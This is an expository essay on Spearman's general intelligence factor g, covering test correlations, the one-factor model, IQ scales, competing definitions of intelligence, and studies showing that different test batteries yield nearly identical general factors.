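# The general intelligence factor as a substitute for a definition of intelligence

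## Mental tests, their correlations and the general factor

The general intelligence factor, written *g*, is a single variable that summarises the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904, and it became the central idea of psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures differences between people. Some researchers also use *g* in place of a definition of intelligence, which psychologists have never agreed on. They argue that any varied set of tests will identify the same general factor, whether or not anybody can say what it is. The same argument is now used in comparisons between people and AI models. Judging the argument requires a little statistics, starting with correlation.

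A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how far two sets of scores go together across a group of people. Take each person's deviation from the average on the first test, x, and on the second, y. Multiply the two, add up the products over everyone in the group, and scale the result:

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

If most people who are above average on one test are also above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is r. A value of 1 means either score predicts the other exactly, and a value near 0 means one score is no use for a straight-line prediction of the other.

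### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, investigated whether children with keener senses were also more intelligent. He tested the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire individually, on a different day for each of three senses. The children had to say which of two tones was higher, which of two grey cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier, and Spearman narrowed the difference until a child could give only about eight right answers in ten. For intelligence, the teachers ranked the children by cleverness at school, and the two oldest children each ranked their schoolmates by common sense outside school. The nine correlations between the three senses and the three rankings were all positive, with a minimum of 0.25 and an average of 0.38.

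He got clearer results at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. There he had examination results in four subjects, which he adjusted for age, and a test of pitch and a ranking in music. The pitch figures come from the 22 boys taking music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
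| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading on *g* | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Psychologists call a set of tests taken by the same people a battery, and they call the pattern in this table, where every correlation is positive, the positive manifold. Nothing in arithmetic forces it. One could imagine that hours spent on Latin come out of the hours for algebra, so that the two would correlate negatively. Yet researchers have found the same pattern in a great many batteries and populations since, and hardly anyone in the field disputes it. (The bottom row of the table will make sense shortly.)

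Crude measurements make correlations look weaker than they are, so Spearman corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation between two kinds of measure by the square root of the product of the correlations within each kind. For the village children, the rankings of intelligence correlated 0.55 with one another, the sensory tests 0.25 with one another, and the rankings 0.38 with the tests. The corrected correlation was therefore 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02. He combined this with two other estimates, arrived at 1.00, and concluded that whatever the sensory tests had in common was also what the rankings had in common. Data from 24 children are weak evidence for so strong a conclusion. A single correlation of 0.38 in a group this small has a standard error of nearly 0.2, the nine correlations all come from the same children, and the estimate of 1.02 must contain some error because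 no true correlation can exceed 1. The positive manifold has held up much better than the claim of a perfect correlation.

A correlation can change considerably, even in sign, depending on who is in the group. Spearman found an example, though he gave it little weight himself. Among 36 younger children at the village school, a good ear for pitch correlated with lower ratings of intelligence (−0.25), because the older children had better ears while the teachers had tended to rate the younger ones as brighter. When Spearman removed the influence of age and corrected for error, the correlation became +0.41. The sample was too small for either number to mean much.

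### The one-factor model

Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on something common to all of them, plus something peculiar to itself. In modern notation, a person's score on test *i* is

x_i = λ_i g + e_i

Here *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, e_i is whatever else affects that test (a specific skill, luck, a bad night's sleep), and λ_i is the test's loading. The test scores and *g* are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The model assumes that the e's are not correlated with *g* or with one another. Under these assumptions, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor.

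Now multiply the equations for two different tests and take the average over people. Every term that contains an e averages out to zero, and the average of g² is 1, which leaves

r_ij = λ_i λ_j

So the model predicts that the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. If three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first and second must correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, the first and third at 0.48, and the second and third at 0.42.

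In practice the analyst knows the correlations and calculates the loadings from them. The square of the first loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. With only three tests, a good fit is weak evidence for the model, because three loadings are chosen to match three correlations. A fourth test provides a stricter check. If its loading is 0.5, it must correlate 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the others, and three products must then be equal. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Spearman later made equalities of this kind his main test of the theory. The preparatory-school table fits the model quite well. The loadings for classics and French imply a correlation of 0.84 or 0.85, and the correlation between the boys' marks was 0.83. For mathematics and pitch, the model implies about 0.50, and the actual correlation was 0.45.

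The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. In the three-test example the shares are 64, 49 and 36 percent, or just under half on average. The usual figure for human batteries is similar, at about 40 to 50 percent. Davide Serpico's encyclopedia article *Intelligence* puts it at about 40 percent, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 percent for the first principal component, a similar measure that many studies use in place of the general factor. A first principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of their total variance as possible, including the part peculiar to each test. A common factor is an unobserved variable in a model and has to account only for the variance the tests share, while the e terms account for the rest.

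A figure such as 45 percent describes differences between people. It does not mean that 45 percent of anybody's ability consists of *g*. If everyone in a group had the same standing on *g*, the factor would explain none of the variance in that group, however able its members were.

Human tests have loadings on the general factor from about 0.1 to 0.9, with an average near 0.6, and the loadings tend to rise with the amount of mental manipulation a test requires. Repeating digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating them forwards, and arithmetic problems have a higher loading than plain sums. Tests of rote memory can be as difficult as tests of reasoning and still have much lower loadings.

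A single general factor does not explain all the correlations between tests, though. In a sample of Scottish people who took the eleven subtests of the WAIS-R, a standard adult intelligence test, all 55 correlations were positive, from 0.14 to 0.72, and the general factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance. Two of the subtests were Block Design, in which people copy patterns with coloured blocks, and Object Assembly, in which they put together jigsaws. If these two shared only the general factor, their loadings of 0.70 and 0.56 would imply a correlation of 0.39. The actual correlation was 0.58, so they must also share something that vocabulary and arithmetic do not. Cyril Burt and other early critics found excess correlations of this kind in their own data, and by 1927 Spearman had reluctantly accepted that there were "group factors" between the general factor and the specific ones.

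Most modern accounts arrange abilities in a hierarchy. The best known, from John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies, has *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the base, as Krakauer describes it. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). They correlate with one another, and *g* summarises those correlations just as a broad ability summarises the correlations among narrower tests. Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who developed the distinction between fluid and crystallised ability, ended with several broad factors and no general factor above them.

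### What an IQ score reports

The IQ score is the most familiar product of mental testing, and it carries less information than people often suppose. It was originally a ratio. William Stern divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and Lewis Terman multiplied the result by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. The ratio makes little sense for adults, since nobody expects a sixty-year-old to perform twice as well as a thirty-year-old. In the 1930s and 1940s, David Wechsler replaced it with the deviation IQ, which Serpico describes as the standard in the field ever since. The publisher gives the test to a norm group of people of similar age and converts the raw scores to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 95 percent of people then score between 70 and 130.

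A score of 115 means that a person is one standard deviation above the average of the norm group, ahead of roughly 84 percent of it. The scale has no zero point that means "no intelligence", so somebody with an IQ of 120 is not a fifth more intelligent than somebody with an IQ of 100. The scale by itself also doesn't show changes that everyone shares. Test performance rose for generations in many countries, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but the average was reset to 100 with each new norm group.

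IQ is still a useful estimate of *g*. On Wechsler's tests, full-scale IQ correlates above 0.95 with scores on the general factor. But a score on *g*, like an IQ score, is a position within some group of test takers.

### Two things that "g" can mean

So far *g* has been a statistical summary, but many people who write about it mean something more. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g* from psychological *g*. Psychometric *g* is the statistical regularity, the variable that an analyst extracts from a table of correlations. Psychological *g* is a single capacity or process in the mind or brain that *causes* the correlations. Anyone who accepts the positive manifold already accepts psychometric *g*, and Serpico reports that it is fairly uncontroversial among scholars as a summary index. Psychological *g* is a hypothesis, and several rival theories predict the same correlations without it.

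Spearman moved between treating *g* as a cause of test scores and treating it as a summary of their correlations. In 1904 he concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", which leaves open whether there is one function or several. He put off the question of what the function was, pointing out that physicists measured electricity without knowing its real nature. He later thought of *g* as "mental energy", but according to *Essence of g*, an article in Science News, he had trouble saying precisely what it measured or how it worked. The equation x_i = λ_i g + e_i does not settle the question, because it can be read equally well as a claim that ability produces scores or as a compact description of a table of correlations.

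The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to use *g* in place of a definition. A summary of test scores is available to everybody, but it describes only those tests. A real capacity behind the scores, if one exists, would be a much better candidate for what people mean by "intelligence".

### The missing definition

Spearman deliberately began without a definition of intelligence. He wrote that his principle was to make no prior assumptions about which mental activity best deserved the name, and to examine everything with a plausible claim to it. He later added the "indifference of the indicator", the principle that a test's surface content does not matter for measuring *g*. His successors did define intelligence, but their definitions differed.

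In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, in which psychologists gave their views on the nature of intelligence and on what research should come next. Edward Thorndike defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". S. S. Colvin defined intelligence as the capacity to learn, and Rudolf Pintner as the ability to adapt to relatively new situations. Lewis Terman emphasized abstract thinking and warned against defining intelligence merely as the ability to pass the tests of a particular scale.

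Thorndike and Colvin, the two who took up *g* here, both opposed the strong version of it. Thorndike thought that assuming "some general power" behind every intellectual task ignored all that psychologists knew about the organisation of intellect. Colvin took general intelligence to be an average of many different factors that correlate positively but far from perfectly. Psychologists could still agree on how to build a test while disagreeing about what it was for, since both men concluded that a tester should sample as many kinds of mental work as possible.

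In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) gathered 70-odd definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They wrote that there was still no standard definition, but they thought the definitions disagreed less than they seemed to, since many say the same thing in different words. From the common features they derived their own definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

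That is probably right about many of the entries but wrong about some important ones. Anne Anastasi defines intelligence as a composite of several functions, not a single ability, and says its make-up depends on what a particular culture requires. Burt defines it as one general capacity that enters into everything a child says, does or thinks. Rewording cannot reconcile these two definitions. In another article of the same year, Legg and Hutter wrote more bluntly that a fundamental problem for AI is that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this at the start of its own search for a definition.

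Two of the psychologists in Legg and Hutter's list took a different approach and said what intelligence is without describing anything that an intelligent person does. Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Arthur Jensen, who spent much of his career defending *g*, called intelligence a general factor that runs through all types of performance. This factor is a pattern in the test results.

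## The argument for measuring a general factor instead of defining intelligence

A definition that points only to a pattern in test results can look like an evasion. There is a serious argument behind it, though, and at full strength it has four premises:

1. Varied batteries of mental tests rank people in almost the same order.
2. Psychologists can mark out the domain of mental tests without first defining intelligence.
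3. The batteries agree because all the tests in them measure one variable.
4. That variable is what the word "intelligence" should mean, for any agent.

If all four are true, it does not matter which tests a psychologist chooses, and nobody needs to say what intelligence is before measuring it.

The first premise would be useful even on its own, because it means that two psychologists with opposed theories of intelligence could each build a test battery to suit their own theory and still rank the same children highest. A sceptic might answer that they chose similar tests because they had much the same idea of intelligence, so the argument also needs a way to identify mental tests that does not rely on any such idea. The third premise explains why the batteries agree and gives a reason to expect that new ones will too. Without the fourth, the psychologists have measured something, perhaps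 something important, but have no grounds for calling it intelligence. The words "for any agent" add the largest claim, because they extend a finding about people to animals and machines.

Most of the material for this argument comes from Spearman, who worked on it for more than twenty years and rejected one popular version of the argument.

### Spearman's way round the definition

In 1904 Spearman set out to determine intelligence "in a definite objective manner" and then to measure it. He planned to do this using correlations, whereas earlier psychologists had used introspection to list mental faculties. He used several estimates of intelligence, from school rank to common sense, without asking which was the real one. When the common element in these estimates seemed to coincide with the common element in the sensory tests, he concluded that "there really exists a something" which could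 provisionally be called general intelligence. He added that this result did not depend on the procedure used to test it.

Spearman was willing to measure intelligence with a task that did not appear to require it. After correcting for measurement error, he put the correlation between general intelligence and pitch discrimination at 0.94, compared with 0.86 for mathematics. He therefore recommended pitch discrimination as a way of diagnosing intelligence, partly because it depended so little on schooling or hard work. He thought a few minutes of testing with a monochord, a one-stringed instrument, was almost as good a guide as a child's rank in the arithmetic class. The 0.94 figure deserves little trust, because it rests on 22 boys and a large correction.

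Spearman also tried to check the inference from agreement to a single variable. He made a target out of numbered horizontal bands, and a man and a woman each shot at the same series of bands more than once. Each shot resembles a test score, because it is an inaccurate attempt at some true number. The man's series of hits correlated 0.74 with one another, the woman's 0.36, and his with hers 0.52. The corrected correlation is 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), which is 1 to within rounding. So the correction can detect a common target where there is one. The experiment could not show that only a common target produces a corrected correlation of 1, because Spearman had set the common target himself.

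Two decades of mass testing made Spearman less willing to use the word "intelligence" at all. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), he found that authorities were split about evenly on whether the word covered memory. The tests differed too, and the American army's left memorising out. Alfred Binet, who devised the first practical intelligence scale in France, included it, although he held that memory only imitates intelligence. Terman included it in his tests for individuals but not in those for groups. There was similar disagreement over imagination, language, attention, control of movement and even sensation. Spearman concluded that "intelligence" had become "a word with so many meanings that finally it has none". He traced the confusion to older philosophers' division of the mind into separate faculties, which popular speech had since combined under one name.

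He thought better definitions would not help much. A definition has to fix exactly what a word covers, and most of the proposals were only statements about intelligence. It might be true, for example, that intelligence is what adapts people to new situations. But psychologists disagreed about what adaptation was, what counted as a situation, and which mental operations did the adapting, so they could all accept the statement only by interpreting it differently.

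Spearman also objected that even if psychologists agreed on a perfectly clear definition of intelligence, it might cover several abilities that were more or less uncorrelated, and then no single number could measure it. Psychologists cannot learn from a definition whether people who are better at one ability tend to be better at the others, because that is a question of fact. This is probably the best reason anyone has given for starting from correlations.

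Terman argued in 1916 that it was unreasonable to demand a complete definition of intelligence before measuring it, since physicists had measured electricity accurately while holding very mistaken views of its nature. Spearman had used the same comparison in 1904, but he later accepted only half of it. A physicist can measure a current without knowing what electricity is, but must know which galvanometer (an instrument that detects a current) is connected to the circuit. In the same way, a tester may not know the essence of intelligence but must have decided which mental operations belong to it. Spearman wrote that we must know "if not what, at any rate which, it is".

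Spearman used correlations to define *g* "by site", as whatever is common to all the abilities whose correlations satisfy the equalities between products that he used to test his theory. He compared this to betting on a card by putting the stake on its back, which specifies the card even though the gambler hasn't seen its face. *g* is therefore a magnitude and not a concrete thing, and Spearman left open whether it would turn out to deserve the name of intelligence. If it did, that would be a discovery about *g*, not part of its definition. The definition does assume that someone has already chosen the tests.

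### The indifference of the indicator

By 1927 Spearman believed that *g* was present in nearly everything the tests had covered, though he admitted some large gaps, including self-awareness and the understanding of other people's thoughts and feelings. He derived from the universality of *g* what he called the theorem of the indifference of the indicator, which states that any two tests measure a person's *g* equally well if they correlate equally with it. Under this theorem, even ridiculous stunts measure the same *g* as feats of logic. He thought this explained why intelligence tests agreed with one another even though their makers had started from confused and conflicting theories and built them in wildly different ways.

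Under the theorem, a test's surface content makes no difference once its loading on *g* is fixed. Testers still can't use just any test, because loadings run from about 0.1 to 0.9. They can make up for modest loadings by using many tests, or, as Spearman put it, by throwing miscellaneous tests into a "common hotchpot". The one-factor model shows why this works.

Take *n* tests that all have the same loading, λ, and add up each person's scores. The total is nλ*g* plus the sum of the e's, where the e's stand for everything peculiar to the separate tests. The *g* parts all point the same way. The e's are uncorrelated, so they partly cancel, and the variance of their sum is only n(1 − λ²). The correlation between the total and *g* is therefore

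r = nλ / √(n²λ² + n(1 − λ²))

A typical test has a loading of 0.6, meaning that it correlates 0.60 with *g*. The total score on four such tests correlates 0.83 with *g*, on ten 0.92, and on twenty 0.96. Two batteries of ten tests each, with no tests in common, will therefore correlate at about 0.85 (0.92 × 0.92), and two batteries of twenty at about 0.92. These correlations are calculated from the number of tests and their loadings, without reference to the tests' content.

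The cancelling fails if the tests share something besides *g*. Suppose all ten are verbal, and each has a loading of 0.4 on a verbal ability independent of *g*, as well as its loading of 0.6 on *g*. The total now correlates only 0.80 with *g*, and adding more tests of the same kind could never raise the correlation above 0.83, so the batteries in the first premise have to be varied.

The psychologist Russell Warne defends the same principle in *In the Know* (2020). He disputes a student textbook's claim that psychologists define intelligence by choosing the items for a test, so that choosing different items would mean adopting a different definition. Warne replies that factor analysis removes what is specific to each task and keeps what the tasks share, so the choice hardly matters as long as the tasks are all cognitive and of several kinds. He cites studies in which the general factors from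 different test batteries mostly correlate at 0.95 or more. He concludes that intelligence, as measured by the *g* factor, is a single ability whatever tasks the tester uses.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The correlations between batteries are strong evidence that the batteries rank people similarly, but they do not show that a single ability lies behind those rankings. The argument also depends heavily on the requirement that the tasks be cognitive. Warne's example of a task with no loading on *g* is running speed, which he considers plainly not cognitive. Most people would agree, but only because they already have some idea of what counts as mental.

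### Boring's narrow definition

The most modest version of the argument comes from Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, a 1923 article for the general readers of *The New Republic*. Boring wrote "Intelligence is what the tests test" to limit what his readers should conclude from a score, but people have quoted it ever since as a joke, or as an admission that the tests measure nothing in particular.

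Boring observed that people differ a great deal in their scores on an intelligence test, that they cannot change those scores much by trying again, and that a second test shows approximately the same differences between them. From this he concluded that psychologists have to define intelligence "at the start", so far as it is "a measurable capacity", by how well people do in the tests. He called this definition narrow and wished that psychologists had picked a technical term, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader. He expected the definition to stand only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

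Boring had a practical reason for being strict. Army psychologists had tested recruits during the First World War and reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed the public. Boring replied that the finding was only about tested intelligence. Skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life. The army had competent surgeons who did badly on the tests, and nobody questioned their value.

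The restriction also weakens some apparent counterexamples. Spearman describes a woman who did very badly on the tests but ran the housekeeping of a fine Fifth Avenue hotel, directing about fifty maids, three carpenters, two decorators and a plumber. Trabue, a psychologist who had built mental tests himself, insisted that she was intelligent despite her scores. This doesn't contradict Boring's definition, because she scored low on what the tests test, while Trabue was using the word in its ordinary, broader sense.

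After defining intelligence, Boring reported what psychologists had learned about it. No test measures pure intelligence, he explained, because each also requires some special ability, but the special abilities are supposed to cancel out when the tester adds up the scores. He was careless with the arithmetic when he suggested that an ability that correlates "60 percent" with intelligence is roughly 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent special ability. On the one-factor model, a factor that correlates 0.6 with an ability accounts for 36 percent of its variance. Boring also compared intelligence to power in physics, and a special ability to a machine that puts the power to use. In his analogy, people who work slowly but accurately are climbing a hill in low gear. The analogy treats the common factor as a cause of performance, which neither his definition nor the correlations in his article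 establish.

The definition still has serious supporters. Han van der Maas and colleagues have defended it in earnest.

### Jensen's proposal to drop the word

Boring regretted the word "intelligence" but thought it was too late to change it. Jensen (1987) disagreed. He saw no scientific value in arguing about definitions, which he considered only conventions, but he objected to using one term for several distinct concepts. Some psychologists used "intelligence" for the sum of all mental abilities, others for *g*, and the "contextualists" had a third meaning.

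Jensen (1994), in *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence*, argued more radically that psychologists could abandon the concept of intelligence and keep all the facts about how people differ. He compared it to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Things went on burning after chemists abandoned the idea. Jensen rejected half measures such as the plural "intelligences" or phrases like "social intelligence", and he did not want a new word to replace "intelligence". In *The g Factor* (1998), he advised scientists to study particular mental abilities and how they vary together, with *g* at the top of the hierarchy.

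In this proposal, *g* replaces intelligence as the subject of research rather than serving as a new name for it. Researchers no longer have to argue about whether a definition is correct, and the hotel housekeeper is no longer a problem, since nobody is saying that she lacks intelligence. But a discovery about *g* is then no longer a discovery about intelligence. Anyone who wants to know whether a chimpanzee or a machine is intelligent gets no answer, only the advice to ask something else, which may be good advice.

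The comparison with phlogiston is not entirely fair. Chemists gave up phlogiston because they had a better explanation of burning. Jensen's complaint was that psychologists cannot agree on what "intelligence" means, which is a reason to prefer a clearer term but does not show that the word refers to nothing.

Jensen was cautious about using the word "intelligence", but he still speculated about what causes *g*. In his 1998 book, he described tests as mere vehicles of *g*, likened *g* to a computer's central processor, and suggested that it reflects the speed or efficiency of processes in the brain. These positions are consistent, since a researcher can refuse to discuss what "intelligence" means and still hold that *g* is a real property of brains. But that claim needs separate evidence, because avoiding the word does not support it.

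### Block and Dworkin's charge

In "IQ, Heritability and Inequality" (1974), the philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin accused testers of switching between a modest version of the argument and a realist one. If a critic asks how anybody knows that IQ tests measure intelligence, the tester can reply that intelligence is simply what the tests measure. This reply is safe because it only defines how the tester will use the word. But when the same tester discusses who is more intelligent and why, readers take "intelligence" to mean a real capacity that they already cared about, and the conclusions interest them only in that sense. The tester's definition gives no reason to think that the tests measure that capacity.

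Block did not think that an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure for measuring it, avoids the difficulty, even for a tester who sticks to it. One can still ask whether people who accept the definition are talking about the same quantity as people who reject it or have never heard of it. He gave the deliberately absurd example of defining a person's intelligence as their weight in pounds on a scale. The procedure is clear and anybody can repeat it, but everybody can see that it doesn't measure intelligence, so they must already know something about intelligence, if only enough to rule out body weight.

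It is easier to judge the charge with the versions side by side.

| | Varied batteries agree | Mental tests can be marked out without a definition | One variable explains the agreement | The variable is what "intelligence" should mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is what the tests test | Needed, or "the tests" would test several things | Not needed, because it takes the existing tests as given | Not needed | True by stipulation, for people who take the tests |
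| Drop the word and study *g* | Needed | Needed | Needed only if *g* is to be a cause | Not needed |
| *g* is a real cause, and it is intelligence | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, as a finding about *g* |

Only the realist version leads to the full conclusion, and it requires all four premises. A tester equivocates by defending the top row and then drawing conclusions that require the bottom row. Boring mostly avoids this, except in his comparison with power. Warne avoids it too, because he is a realist throughout and explicitly rejects the idea that a test defines intelligence. His difficulty is in inferring a single ability from agreement.

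Spearman tried to show that *g* is what people had meant by intelligence all along. He collected cases in which tests and teachers disagreed, and argued that both assessed the same mental power but that effort, health and personal relations distorted the teachers' judgments. The masters at one leading English school agreed almost unanimously that a boy lacked intelligence, although he had done far better in the tests. A week after sending their report, the headmaster wrote again to say that the boy had turned out to be deaf and was relying on lip-reading. The test was the better guide to his intelligence, but that judgment makes sense only if "intelligence" means something other than the test score. The same meaning allowed Trabue to conclude that the hotel housekeeper was more intelligent than her scores indicated. A few cases in which the test was more accurate than the teachers do not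 show that *g* is what people mean by intelligence.

Defenders of testing answer the demand for a definition by pointing out that sciences often measure before they define, as in Terman's example of electricity or the case of the thermometer. The philosopher Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, accepts this, calling the process bootstrapping and saying that a young science can hardly avoid it. In the successful cases, however, the instrument and the theory correct each other until both are better. He argues that intelligence research was circular instead, because testers checked their tests against teachers' estimates and other test scores, refined their idea of intelligence to fit the results, and had no independent standard that could have shown the whole enterprise to be mistaken. Spearman had made a similar complaint in 1927, writing that tests agreed with teachers' estimates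 because testers had selected them to agree, and that for all anybody knew both might reflect mere keenness to show off.

Part of Akbay's evidence is that the leading intelligence scales have kept almost the same contents for a century. This proves little by itself, because a good instrument has no need to change, and if the indifference of the indicator holds, new contents would make little difference to the scores. His stronger point is that the tests are accepted mainly because they are useful for prediction, while the theory of what they measure has advanced much less. Useful predictions are evidence that a score carries information, but they do not identify the variable being measured.

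Measuring first is therefore a reasonable way to begin, and it is all that Boring asked for. The realist must eventually also say what the measured variable is, and this becomes urgent as soon as the agent is not a person. Boring noticed the problem with animals. Psychologists test animals by giving them a maze to learn or a puzzle-box to open, but Boring wrote that neither is a test of intelligence in his sense of the word unless correlations establish the connection.

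## How closely different sets of tests agree

The first premise, that varied batteries of tests rank people in almost the same order, is the easiest of the four to check. A researcher gives several batteries to the same people and compares the results. The difficulty is mostly practical, because a broad battery takes hours and few volunteers will sit through two or three.

Between 1979 and 2000, researchers on the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart invited adult twins who had grown up in different families, along with spouses and other relatives, for a week of psychological and medical tests. In *Just one g* (2004), Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues analysed the scores of 436 of these adults, aged 18 to 79, on three batteries totalling 42 tests.

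### Three batteries and one group of adults

Different psychologists built the three batteries, with different ideas about which abilities to emphasise. The last column of the table shows the average of the loadings that Johnson and colleagues list for the individual tests.

| Battery | Tests | Emphasis | Broad factors | Average loading on *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Ability Battery | 14 | Inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge | 5 | 0.64 |
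| Hawaii Battery, with extra tests | 17 | Nonverbal reasoning and visualising patterns | 5 | 0.57 |
| Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale | 11 | A balance of the two, mostly with free answers | 3 | 0.61 |

The group's average IQ on the Wechsler scale was 118.5, but this was inflated because the norms dated from 1955 and test performance had risen since then. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, adjusted for this rise in almost the same group and found an average of 101.2 and a standard deviation of 14.8, very close to the 100 and 15 of a norm group.

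Johnson and colleagues removed the effects of age and sex from the scores, then fitted a separate hierarchy to each battery, in which the test scores depend on a few broad factors and the broad factors depend on a *g* specific to that battery. They combined the hierarchies in one model and estimated the correlations between the three *g*s, which were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. They also tried a model with a single *g* above all the broad factors. This model should have fitted the data noticeably worse if the batteries measured different general factors, but it did not.

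The batteries could have been more different. Each had a vocabulary test, and two included a test of repeating digits. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that no task appeared twice in the same form, and they allowed some tests to correlate for reasons other than *g*, such as a shared reliance on knowing words. They also rearranged the broad factors in several ways without changing the correlations between the *g*s. The inclusion of twins is a smaller concern. Because relatives resemble one another, 436 of them provide less information than 436 strangers, but the researchers expected this to make the model appear to fit better than it did and to have little effect on the correlations.

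Agreement is more surprising when a battery's makers rejected *g*, as the makers of the Cognitive Assessment System did. They thought that intelligence consists of four processes (planning, attention, and two ways of combining information) and has no general factor, according to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, an online essay defending *g*. Keith, Kranzler and Flanagan gave this battery and the Woodcock–Johnson III to 155 children in 2001. The batteries' general factors correlated at 0.98, according to the testing website RIOT IQ.

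The essay also describes a study of 150 children who attempted 27 tasks devised by Jean Piaget. Piaget wanted to understand the stages all children go through and had no interest in ranking them. Some of his tasks, such as those on the conservation of quantities, are unlike anything in an IQ test. Yet the children's results on Piaget's tasks, both halves of Wechsler's test and a test of school achievement all had loadings of about 0.9 on one factor. The sample contained extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which exaggerates correlations, so 0.9 is probably too high for ordinary children.

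Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, compared six tests in five samples of 83 to 200 children and adolescents. They too found strong correlations between the tests' general factors.

Ree and Earles extracted *g* from a single set of tests by several statistical methods and found that the resulting scores correlated at 0.930 to 0.999. This adds little evidence for the first premise because, as they recognised, it mostly illustrates a theorem that Wilks published in 1938. If many tests all correlate positively, two weighted sums of them with positive weights will correlate almost perfectly, more or less regardless of the weights. The theorem does not guarantee this for two batteries with no tests in common.

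### How much agreement to expect

Separate batteries will still agree closely under fairly weak conditions. Suppose that everyone takes two batteries of *k* tests each, and the tester adds up the scores on each battery. Let *w* be the average correlation between two tests within the same battery, and let *c* be the average correlation between a test in one battery and a test in the other. If *w* is the same for both batteries, the two totals correlate at

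r = kc / (1 + (k − 1)w)

As the number of tests grows, the correlation between batteries approaches c/w. Long batteries therefore agree almost perfectly if their tests correlate as strongly across batteries as within them.

In the one-factor model with every loading at 0.7, any two tests correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, whether or not they come from the same battery. So *c* equals *w*, and the totals agree more closely as the batteries get longer.

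Now suppose that every test in both batteries is verbal and, as in the earlier example, also has a loading of 0.4 on a verbal ability independent of *g*. Any two tests then correlate at 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65. If the second battery's tests are spatial instead, with the same loading on a spatial ability, they also correlate at 0.65 with one another, but at only 0.49 with the verbal tests, because the two kinds share only *g*.

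| Tests per battery | Varied battery with *g* | Two varied batteries | Verbal battery with *g* | Two verbal batteries | Verbal with spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Endlessly many | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Two verbal batteries of ten tests agree with each other better than two varied ones do (0.95 against 0.91), even though each is a worse measure of *g*. Their totals converge on a mixture, 0.7*g* plus 0.4 of verbal ability. A tester who had only verbal tests would see excellent agreement and could not tell that verbal ability was mixed in. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the batteries differ more, which is why the Piagetian tasks are better evidence than another conventional IQ test would be.

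The ratio c/w is a version of the correction for measurement error that Spearman applied to his data on schoolchildren. The correlations between the Minnesota *g*s are also corrected, by a more elaborate method, so the figure of 0.99 is not a correlation between people's total scores on the batteries. With the loadings that Johnson and colleagues report, the one-factor model implies that simple totals on any two of the three batteries would correlate at about 0.9.

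The formula contains only correlations and does not identify their causes. Long batteries will agree whenever *c* is about equal to *w*, whether the correlations have one cause or many.

### The battery that agreed least

Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008), in *Still just 1 g*, repeated the comparison with five batteries and a very different group, 500 Dutch seamen. The batteries included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. The men were close in age, and their range of ability was somewhat narrow. A narrow range usually weakens the correlations between tests, so in that respect this was a harder trial than the Minnesota one.

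The five batteries form ten pairs, and in six of them the two *g* factors correlated at 0.95 or higher. The other four pairs all included the Cattell Culture Fair Test, and the lowest correlation among them was 0.77.

The Cattell test has only four tasks, all pattern-reasoning puzzles that are very similar in method. Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard thought this narrowness partly explained its weaker agreement, and that a good measure of *g* probably needs both verbal and figural content. Major mentions the battery's short length as another possible reason. The batteries in the Minnesota study and the study by Keith, Kranzler and Flanagan, which agreed almost perfectly, each had at least eleven tests.

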